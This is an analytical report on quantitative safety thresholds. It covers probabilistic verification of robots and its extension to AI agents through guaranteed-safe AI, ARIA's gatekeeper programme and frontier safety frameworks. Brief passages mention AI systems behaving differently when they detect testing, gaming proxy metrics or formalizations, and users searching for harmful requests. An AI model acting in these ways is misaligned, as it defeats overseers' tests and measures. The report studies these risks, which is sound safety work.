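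Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use a range of priors instead of one. Their underwater robot searches for valves and turns them, sometimes in muddy water. At one search speed, the prior probability of finding the valves in a given step was between 0.01 and 0.1, and this guess counted for as much as 100 to 300 observations. In 49 simulated missions, the robot found the valves in 85 of 1,566 such steps. The lower and upper estimates are

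(300 × 0.01 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) ≈ 0.047 and (300 × 0.1 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) ≈ 0.062.

They did the same for six other transitions and put the results into formulas from PRISM. The formulas gave a probability between 0.857 and 0.961 of completing the next mission, and between 7.96 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.55 × 10⁻³ of a catastrophic failure.

Such a range may not contain the true probability. Zhao, Robu and colleagues chose the true probabilities for their simulation, and one of the seven, 0.001, lies outside its estimated range of 0.0014 to 0.0032. The range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, it is not constructed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

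The range can widen when the data contradict the prior, which is a useful warning. Suppose the prior range is 0.1 to 0.4, with the same weight as before, and the event happens in 80 of 100 trials. The new range is 0.275 to 0.6. If the event had happened in only 30 trials, the range would have narrowed to 0.15 to 0.375. But even the wider range excludes the observed frequency of 0.8, so the robot should treat it as a sign that something is wrong and not as a reliable estimate.

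### Priors for catastrophic failures

Catastrophic failures need a different method, because engineers usually redesign a robot after one, which makes the old data obsolete. The only data on the current design are then failure-free. Zhao, Robu and colleagues ask experts for a single number, θ, their confidence that the failure is impossible. The method then assumes the worst about the remaining 1 − θ. After n safe steps, the estimated probability of failure per step is at most

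(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) · (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ.

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 safe steps, the estimated probability of failure is 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. With θ = 0.5 it is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, nine times as high. An ordinary 95% confidence limit from the same 1,000 steps would be about 0.003, so much of the reassurance comes from the experts' confidence rather than the data. In the simulation, the failure was possible, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The method erred on the safe side, estimating 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

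Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, extended this approach to continuous time and used it during a mission. Their simulated underwater robot inspects the mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans them if necessary. One requirement is

P≤0.05 [ F damage ],

where damage means catastrophic damage to a chain or the robot. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot updates its estimates and checks its plans for the rest of the mission. At the third chain, it had eight possible plans. All eight met the limits on damage and energy at first, but only seven did after one failed attempt and five after two. As with the parking shield, the limit does not include risks the robot has already taken.

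The experts are 88% sure that the damage rate is below about 10⁻⁸ and 10% sure that it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, which leaves 2% for anything higher. With this prior, the published formula gives an upper estimate of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 time units without damage. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the 2%, which is probably the part of the prior that an expert has thought about least carefully.

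Experts may also find it hard to give a probability for a single transition. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) instead relies on experts' knowledge of results that people can observe. For a fruit-picking robot, experts might know from 200 missions that 80% succeed and that the average mission takes 4.75 seconds. The method searches for transition probabilities that reproduce both figures, then uses them to compute quantities that were not measured, such as energy use.

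The success rate alone would not be enough. Suppose the robot gets into position 90% of the time. It could fail 11% of its picks and never retry, or fail 56% of them and always retry, and 80% of missions would succeed either way. In the second case it makes twice as many picks, so it has twice as many chances to damage something. The average mission time helps to distinguish the two cases.

### When the surroundings change

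A model can be accurate when researchers build it but wrong for the environment where the robot is later used. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. In one of their examples, a simulated robot must get close to a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They built an interval MDP from 200 position estimates in each of 576 squares, and PRISM computed a success probability of at least 0.58. In the environment where they had collected the data, the robot succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

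They then added a constant error to the position estimates. The success rate fell to 0.505 with the smallest error they reported and to 0.025 with the largest. Both rates are below the guaranteed minimum of 0.58, because the guarantee applied only to the original environment.

The test uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the model's ranges still hold. This probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and 0 in all ten changed ones. The test separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues had left out environments with smaller errors, which they could not classify conclusively. The corresponding guarantee needs the ranges to hold everywhere, but they report the median over all squares, so the ranges could be badly wrong in almost half of the squares, including those where a robot might crash, without affecting the result.

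A guarantee can also be correct but too low to be useful. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed success probability was 0.036 with squares 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with squares half as wide, so a designer who had tried only the larger squares might have rejected a good robot.

### Model errors over many steps

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee reflects how reliable the model is. They give a simple example in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved that a system meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

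(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the probability that the model is right n times in a row.

| Steps | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.368 |

The formula requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most ε, given that all earlier steps were error-free. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of completing n steps without error can be as low as 1 − nε, which is 0 for 10,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁴.

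A model's probabilities are rarely exactly right. One way to measure the error is to let ε be the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state. If a patrol robot's model has a collision probability of 0.002 per step and the true value is 0.003, then ε is 0.001. Over 50 steps, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.049. The model's collision probability over those steps is 0.095 and the true one is 0.139, so the actual error is 0.044, close to the maximum. For the delivery robot, the same per-step error changes the 50-step result by only 0.0095, because most trips end early. The formula is also pessimistic when the model's errors are harmless or make the system look more dangerous than it is.

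A specification usually allows some small probability of harm, p. If the verifier proves that the model stays within this limit, the real probability of harm is at most p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly p + nε when nε is small. The EU's indicative target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If each model step lasts a tenth of a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so ε would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹² even if p were zero. Establishing this by observation alone would take about 30 million hours of driving without a single model error.

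An interval MDP is wrong only when a true probability lies outside its range, so ε no longer has to cover ordinary estimation errors. It still has to cover missing hazards, dependent sensor readings and changes in the surroundings. The ranges can also be wrong: at 95% confidence, the method produces at least one wrong range up to 5% of the time, which is far above a target of 10⁻⁷.

In response to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because a plan that works 99% of the time requires a much less accurate model than a proof that the probability of harm is below one in a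 million.

If a verifier proves that the probability of harm is 10⁻⁹ in a model whose errors add up to 1% over the horizon, the proof supports a real-world limit of about 1%. To justify a much lower limit, the developer needs other evidence, such as long operating records or a reason why the model's errors could not lead to harm.

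## What do these studies suggest for setting AI harm thresholds?

A robot's designer can write a safety limit such as "at most 1% per trip" and check it in PRISM. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed-safe AI, a plan for doing the same with AI systems in general. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. In a typical robot study, these are the MDP, the PCTL formula and PRISM.

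Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one possible language for specifications. They also rank ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. A hand-written formula for a limited property, like those in the robot studies, is at level 3 of 7 for specifications, and a verifier that computes a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9 of 10. By this ranking, model checkers are already strong verifiers for the systems they can handle, and most of the remaining work is in the specification and the world model.

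Dalrymple and colleagues think the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally set by collective deliberation. They propose no probability bound or horizon. Their formal definition requires only that the verifier's result lie in "some permissible set". The closest they come to a format is a societal risk curve, which gives the acceptable number of adverse events per year for each size of event.

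It makes sense for engineers not to decide for everyone how much danger is acceptable. But the people who discuss a threshold need to know exactly what it limits, and the robot studies can help with that.

### Later work by the same authors

Dalrymple also directed a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), states the guarantee more precisely: if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of condition B at time t₁ lies within a stated range. This form includes a start state and a time horizon, but gives the probability bound only as "p%". The programme planned to fund social scientists to develop ways for affected groups to decide what risks are acceptable.

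ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check its actions against a specification. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann still describes specifications as upper bounds on the probability of harm and leaves the people affected to decide what level is acceptable.

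Dalrymple, who has since left the post of programme director, now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, but this is a forecast, not a limit. Max Tegmark, another co-author, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to sell artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is for drugs, but he does not specify a bound. A third co-author, Stuart Russell, has given a figure, but only for human extinction.

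### What a threshold must state

Most of the robot studies omit information needed to check or reuse the requirement. These omissions suggest six items to include in an AI harm threshold.

| Item | Why a threshold needs it |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | The dressing robot's limit on aborts restricts a precaution, not an injury |
| Start state | The aircraft studies start 40 seconds before a likely collision, so their results do not describe ordinary flight |
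| Horizon and its unit | The farm robot's probability of injury is for one "tick" of unknown length |
| Probability bound and its justification | Nobody can tell whether 95% successful handovers is strict enough for another factory |
| Exposure covered | A robot that completes each trip safely with probability 0.9 completes ten in a row only 35% of the time |
| Allowance for model error | A robot with a guaranteed success rate of 0.58 managed only 0.505 after its sensor readings shifted |

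The justification for a harm threshold matters as much as the number, because it lets others adapt the number to their own case. They can do this with the aviation targets but not with an unexplained round number.

A robot usually begins each trip in the same place, so the start state is easy to overlook. But an AI agent may begin a session with whatever files, permissions and half-finished work the last one left. If the start state doesn't include those conditions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

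### A complete example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to correct errors in its customer database. All the figures here are invented. The requirement in words is:

*Whenever a session starts with a complete, working backup and the agent's standard permissions, the probability that the company permanently loses a customer record because of the session's first 200 actions must be at most one in a million, whatever users ask the agent to do.*

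The harmful event is a state called "lost". The model enters it when a record the company meant to keep is missing from the database and every backup, or when the agent has scheduled a deletion that will cause this and that nobody can cancel. Without the second condition, the agent could cause a loss just after the horizon and still meet the requirement.

An action is one command to the database. After 200 actions, separate software ends the session and withdraws the agent's access, so the horizon corresponds to a real limit, like a drone's battery life.

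The company bases the bound on its records. It runs 100,000 sessions a year, and when employees did this work, they permanently lost a record about once every five years. After consulting its customers, the company decides to accept one loss every ten years on average. It runs a million sessions in that time, so the bound is one loss per million sessions.

The company reserves half of this allowance for errors in the model. The verifier therefore has to establish

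start ⇒ P≤5×10⁻⁷ [ F≤200 lost ].

The arrow means that the limit applies in every state labelled "start". In PRISM, the property is

```
filter(forall, "start" => P<=5e-7 [ F<=200 "lost" ])
```

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP) in which each step is one action and users' requests have no assigned probabilities, so the bound applies to the worst possible series of requests.

The other half of the allowance is harder to justify. Model errors can add at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ over 200 steps, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per step. To support that figure by observation alone, the company would have to see about 1.2 billion independent actions without a model error, which is 6 million full sessions or 60 years of use.

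The company would do better to keep the backup on a system the agent has no permission to change. A loss would then be permanent only if the backup also failed, and the company may have years of evidence about how often that happens. Working out how much to allow for model error can therefore show a designer that changing the system would help more than improving the model.

### Ten million sessions a day

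A bound of one harmful session in a million might suit a company that runs 100,000 sessions a year. If the developer sells the agent widely and customers run 10 million sessions a day, the same bound allows an average of 10 harmful sessions a day, or 3,650 a year.

Suppose that a regulator instead wants the probability of even one harmful session in a year to stay below 1%. There are 3.65 billion sessions in the year. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to keep each session's probability below

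0.01 / 3,650,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹².

This argument doesn't assume that sessions are independent. If they were, the exact limit would be only about 0.5% higher.

| Sessions | Average harmful sessions per year at 10⁻⁶ each | Limit per session for a yearly probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 a year | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 a day | 3.65 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 million a day | 3,650 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
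| 1 billion a day | 365,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A per-session bound therefore becomes out of date as usage grows. It is safer to set the yearly limit first, divide it by the expected number of sessions, and recalculate when usage changes.

Testing cannot establish a probability of harm as low as 2.7 × 10⁻¹², because that would take about 1.1 trillion independent sessions without harm, or about 300 years at 10 million sessions a day. A developer would instead need to show, for example, that a barrier makes the harm impossible unless several unrelated things fail.

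The sum works without independence, but dependence between sessions strongly affects how the harm is distributed. Suppose that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty update makes one session in 1,000 harmful for the whole year, and that otherwise no session does any harm. The average is still one harmful session in a million, but there would be no harmful sessions in 999 years out of 1,000 and about 3.65 million in the remaining year.

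This system meets the regulator's 1% limit because its yearly probability of any harm is 0.1%. Many people would still prefer 10 small accidents a day to a small chance of millions in one year, especially if that many accidents could together cause something worse, such as the collapse of a payment system. A single probability bound can't express that preference.

A societal risk curve sets a separate limit on yearly probability for each size of event. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests grading harms in bands, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. A regulator could set a maximum yearly probability for each band, with much lower limits for bands with more deaths.

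### Which AI thresholds state a probability and a period?

Other dangerous industries commonly state both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify the model capabilities that require the developer to take extra precautions.

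*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. The table also includes two US state laws and some researchers' proposals.

| Source | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level (April 2025) | Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | None | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Model helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm | None | None |
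| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – | – |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | None |
| Anterola and colleagues | Extra harm from AI-assisted attacks | Part of an expected total | One year |
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | Agent accesses data before authentication | Below 0.01 | None |
| Russell | Human extinction | 10⁻⁸ | One year |

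Only Russell's figure includes both a probability and a time period, and it is a researcher's proposal that no government or company in the table has adopted.

A capability threshold is like a rule that any robot faster than a certain speed needs a safety assessment. Unlike a harm threshold, such a rule doesn't specify how safe the robot has to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on a criterion for stating risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability for it.

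Capability thresholds are easier to check before a model is released. A developer can test whether a model can break into a simulated network, but the probability of a real attack also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

Anterola and colleagues try to connect the two. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected yearly harm as

number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

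The researchers subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the results, and multiply by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for one limited to trusted customers, and possibly higher than 1 for one that people can download, copy and modify. This addresses a problem with the session arithmetic, since a developer can't count sessions that run on other people's computers. The factor values are the researchers' illustrative assumptions.

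Expected harm, like an average per session, doesn't distinguish a small chance of a very large harm from many smaller harms. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack and a certainty of 100 attacks costing $100,000 each both come to $10 million a year. An expected total would also be hard to check afterwards. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 1%, or $5 billion, the increase would be too small to detect in such an uncertain total. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

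The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) offers its limit of 0.01 on the probability of improper data access as an example of a PCTL requirement, so the figure shouldn't become a standard by accident. If improper access occurred once per 100 sessions, a product with 10 million daily sessions would have 100,000 such failures a day.

Russell's limit is far stricter. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports his testimony that people would accept a risk of extinction closer to one in 100 million per year. In the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he derived a similar figure from nuclear power, arguing that if the acceptable probability of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, the probability for extinction should be 10 to 100 times lower.

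The factor of 10 to 100 is a judgement, and arguably a lenient one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a risk of one in ten million per year would mean an average of 0.001 deaths a year. An extinction risk of one in 100 million per year would mean an average of about 80. Russell's limit for extinction would have to be about 80,000 times lower to make the averages equal.

Russell also concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, in an article that quotes AI company leaders' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. Those estimates are given without a time period, so the comparison with his limit depends on the period one assumes. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times Russell's limit. Over ten years it is a million times the limit, and over a single year 10 million times.

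### What carries over from robots

The mathematics of bounded properties is the same for an AI agent as for a robot, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Storm to check a language model that picks actions in small decision tasks. The tool gives the language model a text description of the current state, reads its chosen action, and builds only the part of the MDP that these choices can reach. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PRISM to the text that a language model generates.

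"Memoryless" means that the language model chooses based only on the current state. Most AI agents also use the conversation history, so the states in the model being checked would have to include that history. The number of possible conversations is far larger than the hundreds of millions of states in the biggest drone models.

*ProbGuard* (2025) avoids this by grouping an agent's situations into a few symbolic states. It learns a Markov chain from records of past behaviour, then raises an alert when the computed probability of remaining safe falls below a preset threshold. The study covers household agents and automated driving. However, two situations in the same group may carry very different risks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no other study in its collection that treats safety as a probability, and none that uses PRISM-style checking on the plans of language-model agents.

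Dalrymple and colleagues' main political argument for explicit models is that regulators and the public can challenge the models' assumptions. They compare AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The political argument holds only if outsiders can check that a proof applies to the system in use. Ammann lists this check as an open problem, because a regulator who receives a valid proof still needs a reason to believe the company is running the verified software.

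Narrow AI systems can also have something like a mission. The database agent is one example, and ARIA's programme lists others, including power-grid management and medical devices. Where a task has no natural end, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying the system for a limited period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. A shorter horizon also makes verification easier.

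### What does not

An AI system's actions can still cause harm after an artificial end stops the system. For example, a person may act on a chatbot's medical advice months after the session. The database example avoids this problem by counting an irreversible deletion order as harm, but bad advice has no equivalent moment when harm becomes certain. Some systems also can't safely stop. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a self-driving car needs a backup controller to bring it to a safe state, so the threshold has to include the risk that the backup fails.

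Harm is difficult to define as a state. A collision is easy to recognise, but whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and another action would have led to a better outcome. Someone still has to choose the default level, which is the most disputed number in the definition. Suppose a medical AI chooses a treatment whose outcome rates 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another would have given 0.9. The choice is harmful if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5.

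ARIA's programme often uses "doing nothing" as the baseline. That works for an AI system that proposes a new drug, but not for one already driving a car at high speed, because doing nothing would be disastrous and almost any behaviour would be an improvement. Plain PCTL can't make such a comparison because it counts every harmful event in the model, including those that would have happened without the AI. Dalrymple expects to need an extended language.

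A developer could track something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of complaints, but an AI system that optimises against that measure may find ways to keep it low while doing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that it is often possible to define safety for a whole system even if nobody can define it for each part.

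If a developer uses AI to translate a requirement into a formula, the translation may also be wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which tested two language models on 303 reasoning problems, points out that a proof checker can confirm a proof without confirming that the formula matches the original words. A person can read the one-line database formula but must read the model to check what counts as "lost".

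### Users and AI systems that adapt

Robots' models usually treat people's behaviour as random, as with the janitor who happens to block the robot's path. But some users of an AI system will deliberately search for a request that makes it misbehave. A request that causes harm in one session in a million by chance can cause it in every session once someone finds it and posts it online. People also change their behaviour without malice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a car's test record may stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars.

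These studies treat human behaviour as a set of open choices, without assigning them probabilities, as the database example does with users' requests. This makes the results pessimistic. If any user can make the agent delete both a record and its backup, the highest probability of a loss is 1, however rare such users are. The company then has to remove that ability or make an assumption about how often people will use it.

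An AI system may also behave differently in use than in tests, either because its developer has updated it or because it can tell that it is being tested. Probabilities learned from test records would then be wrong. The modeller can also leave the agent's actions unspecified, so that the bound holds whatever the agent does within its permissions. This removes the need to predict the agent's behaviour, but only a tightly restricted agent is likely to pass. In the database example, meeting the bound would again depend mostly on the separate backup.

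### Nobody has a trusted world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, objects that guaranteed-safe AI merely replaces the problem of showing that an AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Threat modelling is a good way to choose which events a specification should cover, but it doesn't provide their probabilities.

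Another objection in the talk is that neural networks are far too large for formal verification. This is a weaker objection to guaranteed-safe AI, because the verifier can check a system's proposed actions without analysing the network that produced them. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a more general limit, which is that any sound formal system will be unable to certify some cases, however much computing power is available. A gatekeeper can block whatever it can't verify, but it will then also block some safe actions.

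In the replies discussed in the previous section, Dalrymple and colleagues rely mainly on including the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, citing methods that learn a world model and measure how much accuracy it loses by simplifying. A measured error is useful only if it is small compared with the harm threshold, which is a strict requirement when the threshold is one in a million. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that good predictions don't make a model safe to plan with, since errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to dangerous decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction and describes them as challenging to construct.

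How much of a world model a developer needs depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. According to the talk, a similar proposal to prove that sequences are safe for humans is far beyond present biology. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of sequences and a reliable way to compare them, but no model of the human body. A threshold for such a machine could be very strict and still be checkable, though it would cover only the pathogens on the list.
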